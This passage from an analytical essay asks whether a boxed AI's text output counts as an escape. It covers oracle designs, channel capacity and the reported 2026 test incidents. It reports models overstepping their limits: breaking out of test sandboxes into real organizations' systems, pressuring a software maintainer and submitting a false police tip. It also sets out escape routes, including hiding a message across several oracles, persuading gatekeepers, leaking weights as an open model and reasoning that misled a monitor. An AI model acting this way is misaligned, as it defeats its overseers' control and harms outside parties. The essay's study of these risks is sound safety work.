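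For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They offer no way to measure that length, which surely depends on the reader and what they can do.

The Oracle is rewarded for its choice from the list. If the list names companies on a stock exchange, and the question is which stock will do best over the next week, the Oracle can receive 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst and proportionate amounts in between. People read this Oracle's answers before the outcome is known, so it can increase its reward by making self-fulfilling predictions, since naming a stock may prompt investors to buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. They warn that the worst questions are those where the Oracle can make an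 unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

They also suggest a method for matters that are hard to judge even afterwards. Given a list of research projects, the operators could fund the one the Oracle picks and another picked at random, then reward the Oracle for how much better its choice turns out. People can compare the two by their own standards, without defining success beforehand.

The design also requires the Oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer. An Oracle that also pursued later rewards could spread a dangerous message over many answers, each harmless by itself. Using several Oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each Oracle chooses from 32 safe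 messages, but together they can produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, not all of which are known to be safe. If the operators can't grade the first half until they have the second, both Oracles gain by completing a message that gets them released.

The remedy is to split the question into parts that people can verify one at a time, and to grade and shut down each Oracle before starting the next. Armstrong's companion paper recommends several Oracles for a different purpose, catching lies. Each of those Oracles answers the whole question without communicating with the others, so a lie succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. Whether more Oracles make the operators safer depends on whether their answers duplicate or complement each other.

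### How much a channel can carry

A channel's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages it allows. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16.6 bits.

| Permitted output | Possible messages | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 |
| One of 26 companies | 26 | 4.7 |
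| A probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | 10 |
| One token | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| An answer of 500 tokens | 10<sup>2,500</sup> | about 8,300 |

An answer of 500 tokens, somewhat under a page of English, can carry as much information as 8,300 yes-or-no answers. This is an upper limit, because almost all of those 10<sup>2,500</sup> sequences are gibberish. If only ten tokens would read naturally at each step, the capacity drops to about 1,700 bits. That still allows far too many messages for anyone to inspect in advance, whereas the operators of a yes-or-no Oracle can think through both answers before they ask.

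The information a narrow channel carries adds up over time, so twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one message from about a million. The channel can also carry information that the operators forget to count, such as the timing of an answer. If the Oracle can answer at any second within a minute, and somebody notices which one, the delay alone carries up to 5.9 bits, while the yes-or-no answer carries at most one. Releasing every answer at a fixed time closes this leak.

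An answer of only a few bits can still be harmful, since even a "yes" can lead a company to build a factory. The number of bits measures how freely the system can compose a message. The stakes depend on the question, which the operators choose.

### Assumptions that a language model may not meet

Some of these requirements are easy to meet with a language model. Operators can start a fresh copy for every question and delete it afterwards. They can also limit the model to a fixed list of answers, since ordinary software picks each token and can exclude any that aren't permitted.

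Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the Oracle as an agent that maximizes its reward within an episode, but a language model trained with rewards may not pursue reward, or anything else. If training has left it with a lasting goal in the world, switching it off before people read its answer wouldn't protect them, because it could still write the answer to influence later events, as a person does with a will. The counterfactual Oracle would then fail completely. Restricting the system's output to a short list of answers would still limit the damage, whatever its aims.

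Training on human ratings also conflicts with the counterfactual design, because the reward comes from outputs that people see. Armstrong's companion paper warns that an Oracle trained by human feedback would learn that certain responses increase its reward and model the people who give that reward. Training with automatic checks, such as tests for computer code, fits the design better.

Free text has no obvious true value to compare it with. A developer can score a profit forecast of 6 against an actual profit of 7.8, but if the model adds a paragraph of explanation, the score still covers only the number. The reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is honest, so cautious operators would delete it, although many users would consider it the most useful part.

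Companies rarely run a language model in isolated episodes. In a conversation, the model receives the earlier exchange along with each new message. Thousands of copies may also be running at once, long before anyone has graded their answers, which breaks the rule about finishing with one Oracle before starting another.

### Limits on what the system learns

Operators could also tell the system as little as possible. Armstrong ranked this among the less useful precautions, because the Oracle "can deduce huge amounts of information from any question we ask". He added that people cannot calculate how much they are giving away.

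For a language model, the difficulty is mostly what it learned in training. A short input can unlock a great deal of stored knowledge, as a password unlocks a long file. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes only 33 bits, and a question of a few sentences can contain many times that. If the question shows that the reader is a tired nurse, the model can use everything it has learned about nurses and tiredness.

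Withholding information is more promising if it begins before training. A program that has seen only formal mathematics would know far less about people than a model trained on the internet, although the choice of problems and notation would still reveal something about its makers. But such a program could answer only mathematical questions.

### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an encyclopedia page by Yudkowsky and others, uses a dialogue to take the case for narrow channels to its logical conclusion. Alice (not the Alice who makes the drug) proposes a series of boxes, and Bob finds fault with each.

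Alice begins with a computer sealed in a chamber on the Moon that can send back answers only by radio. Bob worries that the machine could manipulate the radio waves through the currents in its circuits, so Alice adds three layers of simulation to hide the hardware from it. Bob replies that it can still manipulate the human who reads the answers. Alice won't tell it about humans, but Bob thinks it could infer a lot from its own code. She then limits the answer to a few bits, fixes the time of delivery, and suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob objects that the system might use even this answer to steer the future toward a hostile AI.

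Alice then proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and have the AI try to prove it within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A separate program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the proof and the checker. Bob agrees that this "might actually work".

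Both of Alice's last two proposals release about one bit, so capacity can't explain why Bob accepts only the second. He rejects the first because people would have to take the AI's word about the policies. In the second, the bit comes from a proof checker, and a working checker never outputs 1 for an invalid proof, however cunning the system that wrote it. A 0 is less informative because it may mean that the theorem is false, that the proof was too hard to find or that the AI held it back. Over many theorems, an AI could still send a message by choosing which proofs to withhold.

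Bob still objects that the box is "now useless". Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that such a box would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but he thinks it would advance his own field, the theory of safe AI, by perhaps a month, because most of the work there is thinking up the right theorems. When Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems too, Bob answers that this would give it "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence how people design future AI.

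His standard is demanding. Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes the central difficulty as finding a channel that the AI can't use to manipulate its operators but that carries information important enough to be "pivotal or game-changing". Most people would call a box useful if it advanced mathematics by decades, but it would fail that test.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of Alice's example. He published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A person reading day and night at ten seconds a line would need more than five years to finish it.

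Mathematicians accepted the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
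- Several separate checkers accepted the proof.

This strongly supports the point Bob conceded in the dialogue. People who had no reason to trust the prover and no time to read its work could rely on the result within a day.

They could do so because people had fixed the statement beforehand. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how a statement can go wrong. It gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*<sup>n</sup> + *b*<sup>n</sup> never equals *c*<sup>n</sup> when *n* is 3 or more. This version is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice at once, but some statements are much longer. An AI-generated library supplies the definitions for a recent proof of the theorem classifying finite simple groups, and the crucial ones take up about 5,600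 lines. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. When an AI writes the definitions as well as the proof, people once again have to read its output to know what the 1 means.

The checker is also a program that reads whatever the AI gives it, so a bug in it could be a way out of the box, or at least a way to get a false theorem accepted. AI agents found such bugs in Lean's checker in 2026. In response, Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of them with a proof that it is consistent (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Claude wrote that checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official checker verified the proof. Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that the fear that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving its theorem was theoretical so far, and that he had not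 seen an agent try it without being asked.

Even compiling a proof carries some risk, because Lean files can contain code that runs on the reader's computer, so the Xena blogger ran Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox. For the Riemann proof, the communities ran the checkers on an inert export, which malicious code in the original files could not have reached.

Alpöge worked with Claude at length, and information flowed freely in both directions, so this was not a trial of a box. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement, in which he said that he had guided them to the right situation before Claude left him "in awe". He then published the whole proof, which Alice's thermite would have destroyed. If her box had returned a 1, a mathematician who was already 99 percent sure that a proof existed would have gained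 about 0.014 bits of information and no new idea about prime numbers.

Mathematicians want to understand the ideas behind the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain them. Rubinstein has begun a guide in ordinary mathematical prose, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. No checker certifies the prose, so anyone who learns the proof from such a guide must judge the explanation themselves.

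The proof also had plenty of room for other content. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A checker tests only whether each step is valid, not why the author chose it. Nothing suggests that Claude hid anything in the longer version, but someone who reads a proof is exposed to far more of Claude's output than someone who learns only that it passed.

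Bob's charge of uselessness looks weaker outside pure mathematics. Breitner knew in advance that he wanted to prove his checker would never accept a false proof, and the theorem gives people who will never read the program's code more reason to trust it. Programmers could extend this to other software by letting an AI write any amount of code and accepting only code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. But the proof guarantees only what the specification states, and nobody can write a specification that covers everything a new drug might do to a patient.

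Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better. A checker's verdict is a narrow channel when it goes to a human reader, but developers can also use such verdicts as rewards, millions of times over, to train a more capable system.

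## The case against calling text an escape

The designers of narrow channels agree with Yudkowsky that free text is dangerous. Other critics deny that text is an escape. They argue that a model is still in its box after it writes a paragraph, and that whatever happens next is done by the person who read it.

### The reader's choice

Text can't unlock a door unless someone reads it and chooses to act on it, and that person could choose not to. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal chain leading back to the first person. By this reasoning, if a burglar studies a manual that a locksmith published, the burglar caused the burglary. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly describes persuasion as giving people reasons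 that they can inspect and reject.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and predict that it will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They also object that existing tests of persuasion are poor evidence on this question. In some tests the subjects had nothing to lose, and in others they were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but their result has the same limitation, because the most any participant stood to give up was a £1 bonus.

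*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, quotes the forecast word for word, calls it baseless and says that events are already proving it wrong. The reply mentions suicides linked to chatbots, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases don't show that AI outdoes trained people, and the chatbots' contribution is hard to establish. But they are a reminder that a forecast about typical readers is weak evidence about the most susceptible ones. If a text moves one reader in a million to do something terrible, it almost certainly won't move a lone gatekeeper, but a system with 100 million readers will move about 100 of them.

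Even if the forecast is right, a system that only matched trained humans at persuasion could still escape by influencing a gatekeeper. Con artists talk people out of their savings, and callers who pretend to be from the IT department talk employees out of their passwords.

The words "against their own self-interest" narrow the forecast further. A gatekeeper who releases a system in return for a share of its profits is acting out of self-interest, so a successful bribe is not a counterexample. Neither is Alice, who wants the drug and has good reason to follow the recipe. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues more generally that it will usually be in the reader's interest to trust a capable AI, although people imagine a salesman working on a reluctant customer. The outcome then depends on whether the reader notices that something is wrong.

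Hart and Honoré's principle requires the second person's act to be informed, and this creates an exception that fits Alice well. If a poisoner hands a nurse a bottle of poison labelled as medicine and she gives the patient a dose, the poisoner is still responsible. Criminal lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent. The appeal to choice is therefore strong when a gatekeeper weighs an open argument for release, but weak when a chemist follows a recipe she can't fully understand.

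Some sceptics think that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon argues this, and Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AIs can out-debate people but "can't make you listen". This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon swing elections, but it offers little reassurance about a gatekeeper, whose job is to listen to the model.

Institutions may offer better protection than individual readers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organizations to change more slowly, which will limit AI's effects. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Alice couldn't put her drug on the market alone. Trials would catch many bad drugs, though probably not one whose harm appears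 after ten years. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how to make drug testing faster. Faster testing would benefit patients, but the delay is part of what separates an AI's text from its effects, so anyone who shortens it needs to know which dangers it was catching.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the "normal technology" view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI taking over the research that improves AI. The 2025 essay dismisses the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that, along with the idea that people can control advanced AI without giving it the right goals. Much of the disagreement about text is therefore about which systems will exist, since Yudkowsky's gatekeeper faces a system that Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect anyone to build.

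### A program that only predicts

Escape by influence requires that the words serve the system's ends, and many sceptics doubt that a language model has any. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organization now called MIRI. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than he could, yet doesn't want him to go anywhere. He distinguished an agent from a tool by what the program does with its calculations:

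| | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Work out which action would most increase some quantity | Work out which action would most increase some quantity |
| Second step | Carry out that action | Show the user the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives |

Karnofsky thought a tool might misunderstand a question, but he saw no reason to expect it to deliberately deceive in how it displayed the results. He also thought such a tool, unlike a boxed agent, would not be trapped, since it would have no wish to leave.

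*Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, gives a version of this view for language models. A model such as GPT-3 can write a murderer's confession and a nun's prayer, but it would be odd to attribute either character's aims to the model. janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern what every creature does without sharing any creature's goals. Similarly, the simulator need not share any goals that the characters it produces may have.

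The first stage of a model's training supports this view. The model receives text that people have already written, and for each token *x*<sub>t</sub> it pays a penalty of

−log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | all the tokens before it)

where *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. The file is fixed. Nothing the model predicts can change the next word, so this training never rewards a prediction for what it causes. In this respect the model resembles Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle, which earns its score only when nobody reads its answer.

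Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace the idea of a superintelligence with its own interests to the science fiction of the 1990s, particularly Vinge's. They call it a scandal that the idea still shapes debate. The idea's origin may explain why people so readily picture a boxed model as a prisoner, but it doesn't show whether a particular model has goals.

Yudkowsky answered the view of models as simulators in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that predicting what people write is much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page shows a scrambled code, followed by the word it was made from. The code comes from a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. If the word is six random letters, the page's author had to run the function only once, but a reader trying to predict the word might have to try all 26<sup>6</sup>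 possibilities, or about 309 million. Scientific papers are similar, because the scientists could watch the experiment, but a model that predicts their results section has to work out what happened.

Training therefore keeps rewarding better predictions long after the model has matched the people it predicts, and Yudkowsky believed it would be surprising if the resulting model thought like a person. This is a good argument against assuming that a text predictor will stop at human ability, but it doesn't show that the predictor wants anything, since a perfect code-breaker might care only about codes, or about nothing.

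Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a different problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They assume, for the sake of argument, that a model only predicts. Operators who want brilliant research will describe a setting in which it might appear, and the model will predict what comes next. To predict well, the model has to account for who might have written the text, so if the most likely author is a hostile AI, a good predictor will write what that AI would write.

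Bayes' rule shows how the difficulty of the request affects this, here with invented numbers. Suppose the model gives a 1 percent chance that an unknown text comes from a hostile AI. The operators then ask for a result so difficult that a human author would produce it once in 100,000 attempts, and the AI once in ten. The chance that the author is the AI becomes

(0.01 × 0.1) ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99

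If the operators had asked for a shopping list, which either author could write equally well, the chance would have stayed at 1 percent. The danger is greatest for the inventions that people most want from a boxed system. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for results only slightly beyond what people could do, or describing a world without such an AI.

Strictly speaking, nothing has escaped in this scenario. The text serves the goals of an imagined superintelligence, and the model that wrote it isn't trying to make the plan work. The sceptic is right to object to the word "escape", but someone who follows the instructions suffers the same harm as if the superintelligence were real. The scenario does require a model that can work out what a superintelligence would write and that will write it. A weaker model would produce something closer to the plan of a villain in a novel.

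The description of a model as a pure predictor also fits best before developers adjust the model with human ratings, as they usually do and as Yudkowsky's item 10 assumes. Ratings reward a text almost entirely for its effect on a reader, which the first stage of training never does. A model trained on ratings may learn only to produce text that raters score highly, with no plans for what happens afterwards. But Karnofsky trusted the tool's display because the program had no stake in how users took it, and training on users' reactions removes that reason.

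### Goals that come with the prompt

Whether a model has goals of its own matters less if anyone can give it one in a sentence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the general point that even an AI with no wants will act as if it had them. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in detail, using 252 conflicts that paired 14 goals with 18 harms. In each, the model had to either do the harm to protect its assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal.

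They first had the model choose between two labels and recorded the probability it gave each. They also had it compare the goals by importance and the harms by severity. A formula that added a score for the goal and subtracted one for the harm explained about 56 percent of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23 percent, and severity alone 30 percent. The model behaved roughly as if it were weighing the goal against the harm.

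In a second test, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted a one-token answer into the transcript as though the model had given it, then asked the model to act. The model issued the harmful command about 98 percent of the time after an inserted harmful answer and about 3 percent of the time after an inserted refusal.

They then put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios and varied how much the model had to do:

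| What the model had to do | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Issue a command, with all the facts in the prompt | 73.8% |
| Work in a simulated mailbox, told that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45.3% |
| Work in the mailbox with the relevant messages open, and infer which action would save the goal | 25.4% |
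| Find the relevant messages as well | 2.8% |

The second row is the closest to a boxed model, which can describe an action but not take it. In that row, the model proposed the harmful action nearly half the time. The low rate of harm in the last row mostly reflects runs in which the model neither took the harmful action nor refused. These made up 84 percent of the runs, and about one in six of the rest ended in harm.

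Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and these percentages may not hold for newer models. The scenarios also force a dilemma that operators would rarely set up on purpose. Another AI classified most of the responses. One of the researchers checked 30 runs from the hardest mailbox test and agreed with the AI on 25.

Still, the experiment weakens the objection that a model has no aim for its words to serve. A goal stated in a line of the prompt was enough, even though it was neither lasting nor learned in training, and operators write such lines all the time. A company that tells a model to increase sales gives it a goal, which the model may pursue by means the company would forbid. But the study doesn't show that a model has the patience of Vinge's prisoner. A goal given in a prompt normally ends with the conversation, so a plan that takes years would require someone to keep assigning the goal.

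### If every author has escaped

Antonio Gramsci wrote his *Prison Notebooks* while imprisoned by Mussolini's government. They influenced left-wing politics for decades after his death, but nobody says that he escaped. If influence counted as escape, every imprisoned author with a reader would have escaped, and so would every boxed system whose operators had learned anything from it. The word would then not distinguish a box that had failed from one that was working perfectly.

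The choice of word also affects what people worry about. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the terms used for computer systems "actively distort our cognitive understanding" and misdirect public concern, citing talk of superintelligent entities escaping human oversight as an example. "Escape" suggests a creature that wants to be free and a moment when it gets out, but Alice's drug involves no such moment. A team watching for a jailbreak might check every conversation for signs of pleading and never test the drug for long enough.

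Defenders of the term "escape" can reply that words can defeat the purpose of a box just as a broken lock can. Prisons read inmates' letters because a gang leader can order a murder from his cell. He hasn't escaped, but the cell has failed to serve its purpose. This is a good reason to guard a model's output channel, but a weaker reason to call whatever comes through it an escape.

Text could be counted as an escape only when its effects serve the system's ends. This would rule out Gramsci's case for most boxed systems, and the umbrellas too, but operators can't observe a model's ends. The requirement is also too broad, because it would count excellent, honest answers as an escape if the system's goal were to keep running. Such answers would serve that goal, as an employee keeps a job by doing it well.

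A narrower definition would count only influence that the operators did not intend and cannot trace. It has the advantage of not mentioning the system's goals. However, it excludes the most famous case, in which a system talks its gatekeeper into opening the box. The operators can trace how that happened because the conversation is in the log, but tracing it doesn't put the system back in the box.

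"Did not intend" is also too broad. Nobody who asks for a new drug intends the particular molecule. The operators' objections are a better test than their intentions. An improved definition would cover *influence that the operators would have stopped if they had understood it, but did not recognize in time to stop*. The definitions give different results:

| Case | Any influence | Serves the system's ends | Unintended and untraceable | Operators would have stopped it, but recognized it too late |
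|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast leads people to carry umbrellas | Yes | No | No | No |
| A system that wants to get out persuades its gatekeeper, and the log records how | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A system puts a hidden effect into a drug for its own purposes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model with no goals gives a wrong dose by mistake, and a nurse follows it | Yes | No | Only if nobody finds the error | Yes |
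| A government orders propaganda from its model | Yes | Only if the model also gains | No | No |

A drawback of leaving the model's goals out of the definition of escape is that the wrong dose counts as one. Most people would call it an accident, and engineers fix accidents differently from plots. But when a patient falls ill, the operators may not know whether the cause was an accident or a plot, and either way they need to stop the model's advice from reaching other nurses. The definition classes the propaganda as misuse, which seems right, since a better box would only help the government keep control of its model.

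This definition supports the sceptics, because it treats an unrestricted text channel as a possible route for an escape, not as an escape in itself. Whether a box with such a channel works depends on who reads the output, what they do with it and how quickly they notice a problem. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, the distinction makes little practical difference, because readers would never notice in time. For weaker systems, it helps distinguish boxes whose text channel needs to be closed from those that need better readers.

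Operators could measure some of the influence by withholding a random share of the answers and comparing outcomes with and without them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, this would show how much a published forecast had raised a company's profit. The method works for effects that are common and appear quickly. If a drug does its damage slowly, comparing the patients who took it with those who didn't would reveal the harm too late for those who took it.

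## The view that practice has overtaken the box question

The arguments so far assume that the model is in a box and that only text leaves it. Some people think this assumption is obsolete because developers have connected their models to the internet, to software that runs code and to users' accounts. A model with these connections can act on the world without first persuading a gatekeeper. If that view is right, it hardly matters whether text alone counts as an escape.

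### "They won't"

Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they discuss whether developers can keep an AI in a box, and their answer begins, "They won't." They recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics used to say that nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom, and that its builders would let it deal only with trained and suspicious gatekeepers. They now find that idea "rather quaint".

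Their explanation is mostly commercial. An assistant that can read a customer's email and search the web makes more money than one that can't, and smaller companies connect each new model to every tool they can find. This creates far more activity than people can monitor. A company that held back would lose control of the future to a more reckless one, as Yudkowsky argued in item 5 of *AGI Ruin*.

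Yudkowsky and Soares use "They won't" to predict what developers will do, and the story of Alice to discuss what a box could achieve. They need both arguments because a reader convinced by the prediction might propose a law that forces developers to build boxes.

People sometimes dismiss the question of whether a boxed system would be safe by predicting that few developers will build one. In an online thread called *AI box question*, somebody asked what could go wrong if a superintelligence could reply only with "Yes", "No" and a few other stock phrases. One reply doubted that boxing was "a live debate anymore", since people were "lining up to give full web access" to models whose abilities nobody fully knew. That may explain why few developers build such a system, but it doesn't show whether the system would be safe.

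In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, Goedecke agrees that models don't have to persuade anyone, because people will hand over access "just to see what will happen". But he thinks technical escape has become harder in one respect. People in the early debate imagined a program small enough to hide on any hacked computer, whereas a leading model may need twenty or thirty expensive data-centre chips, and their owner would notice.

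In his scenario, the model obtains its own weights and publishes them as the work of an invented company. Firms compete to host any strong model that is free to download, so they would pay to keep this one running. He admits that obtaining the weights is probably the hardest part. The later steps resemble Alice's case, since the hosts need only believe that the model is useful, which would be true.

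### From chat to agents

Developers connected their models in steps, which their own announcements record:

| Date | Release | What the model could reach |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | OpenAI's WebGPT, a research project | Search results and existing web links |
| November 2022 | OpenAI's ChatGPT | The user, through conversation |
| March 2023 | Plugins for ChatGPT | Web pages, a sandbox for running code, other companies' services |
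| October 2024 | "Computer use" for Anthropic's Claude | A desktop, through its screen, cursor and keyboard |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | Websites, including their forms and buttons |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Code | A programmer's files and command line |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Websites, code and connected accounts such as email |

Before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI gave a model called WebGPT a browser that could only send search queries and follow links. OpenAI warned that even this could have side effects. It judged the model nowhere near capable enough to exploit them dangerously, but said the risk would increase with capability. Its 2023 browser plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, a limit OpenAI chose for safety. Less than two years later, OpenAI was promoting Operator's ability to fill in forms.

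With these tools, software carries out many of the instructions that a reader once had to act on, without the pause in which Alice could reconsider. When a person is still involved, they often approve an action instead of weighing an answer.

This history strongly supports the forecast for commercial products. It is weaker evidence about laboratories, where developers test models before they know what the models can do. Babcock and colleagues proposed boxes for that stage, and several such boxes failed in 2026.

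### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were taking a test of hacking skill, and Schneier says in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that they went looking for the answers.

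The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude got into the real systems of three organizations. That is only about one run in 23,500, but developers make a great many runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left the connection open. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent AI evaluator, Anthropic found a fourth incident among runs that its first search had missed. It then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

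According to Anthropic, no model copied itself out of its test environment or deliberately tried to leave it. These incidents were still technical escapes in the sense used here, because the models acted on outside computers without permission.

The word "escape" applies less clearly to a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August, in which a model's actions included pressuring the maintainer of a software project. The institute said the model did not escape its sandbox, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, so the model had no barrier to break. In nine of 43 runs, however, the model went beyond what the testers had allowed. Whether this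 counts as an escape depends on whether the box is defined by its technical barriers or by what the testers permitted.

Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. By September it had become more critical of the models, which tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real and took harmful actions to finish a narrow task. The company found no goals beyond that task and no attempt to hide anything. The harm came from the means the models chose, the risk that Jaipersaud and Creager's experiments with assigned goals had suggested.

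These incidents don't show that words alone can get a system out of a box. The models had tools that ran their commands, so neither case tested whether a model could talk a gatekeeper into running them. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which supports using boxes. But OpenAI's environment was supposed to be sealed, so its case is a reason not to rely on them.

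Anthropic checked whether its new automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have caught the first three incidents. They would have missed the most serious one, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. This is close to a boxed model persuading its guard not to raise the alarm, although the guard here was a program and nothing suggests that the model was trying to fool it. Monitors that watch and block actions as they happen caught this kind of behavior reliably.

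Human readers made a similar mistake. In its July report, Anthropic said that Claude believed it was in a simulation, and based this largely on Claude having written that it was. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. Its staff had the full transcript, good reason to be suspicious and no deadline set by the model, though they did want to publish quickly. This is better evidence about readers than the break-ins are, but it doesn't show that a text could make them open anything, only that they misjudged one.

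In October Anthropic described further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some of them, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (2026) that one such form was a false tip about unsolved murders, sent to a Philadelphia police site. Claude needed web access to send the tip, but after that the tip's effect depended on whoever read it. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently went no further.

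### The return of the box

After the summer's incidents, developers began boxing their models again. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run every hacking test by default in a sealed sandbox, whose only permitted outside connection is to the model itself. It also asked them to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed, and to first have the model try to break out under close supervision.

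Anthropic also changed what it tells the model. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If a model has been told it has no access and then finds a connection, it can treat that statement as evidence that the connection is fake, but an instruction not to access the internet still applies.

In October Anthropic went further and cut live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut was to last until the company could guarantee control of its agents. The UK institute has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests.

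The claim that developers won't box their models is therefore no longer quite true. They box models during testing, but not the ones they sell. OpenAI makes this division explicit in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company uses sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start to use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment once customers do.

A model can thus have less freedom in the laboratory than after its release. Anthropic's reason is that it runs the hacking tests without the safeguards on its released models. This makes sense if the safeguards work, but it means that the box protects the public only temporarily.

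These sandboxes also do little to contain text, because people and programs still have to read the transcript of each test. The safety of the text channel makes a practical difference only now that developers are closing the other channels.

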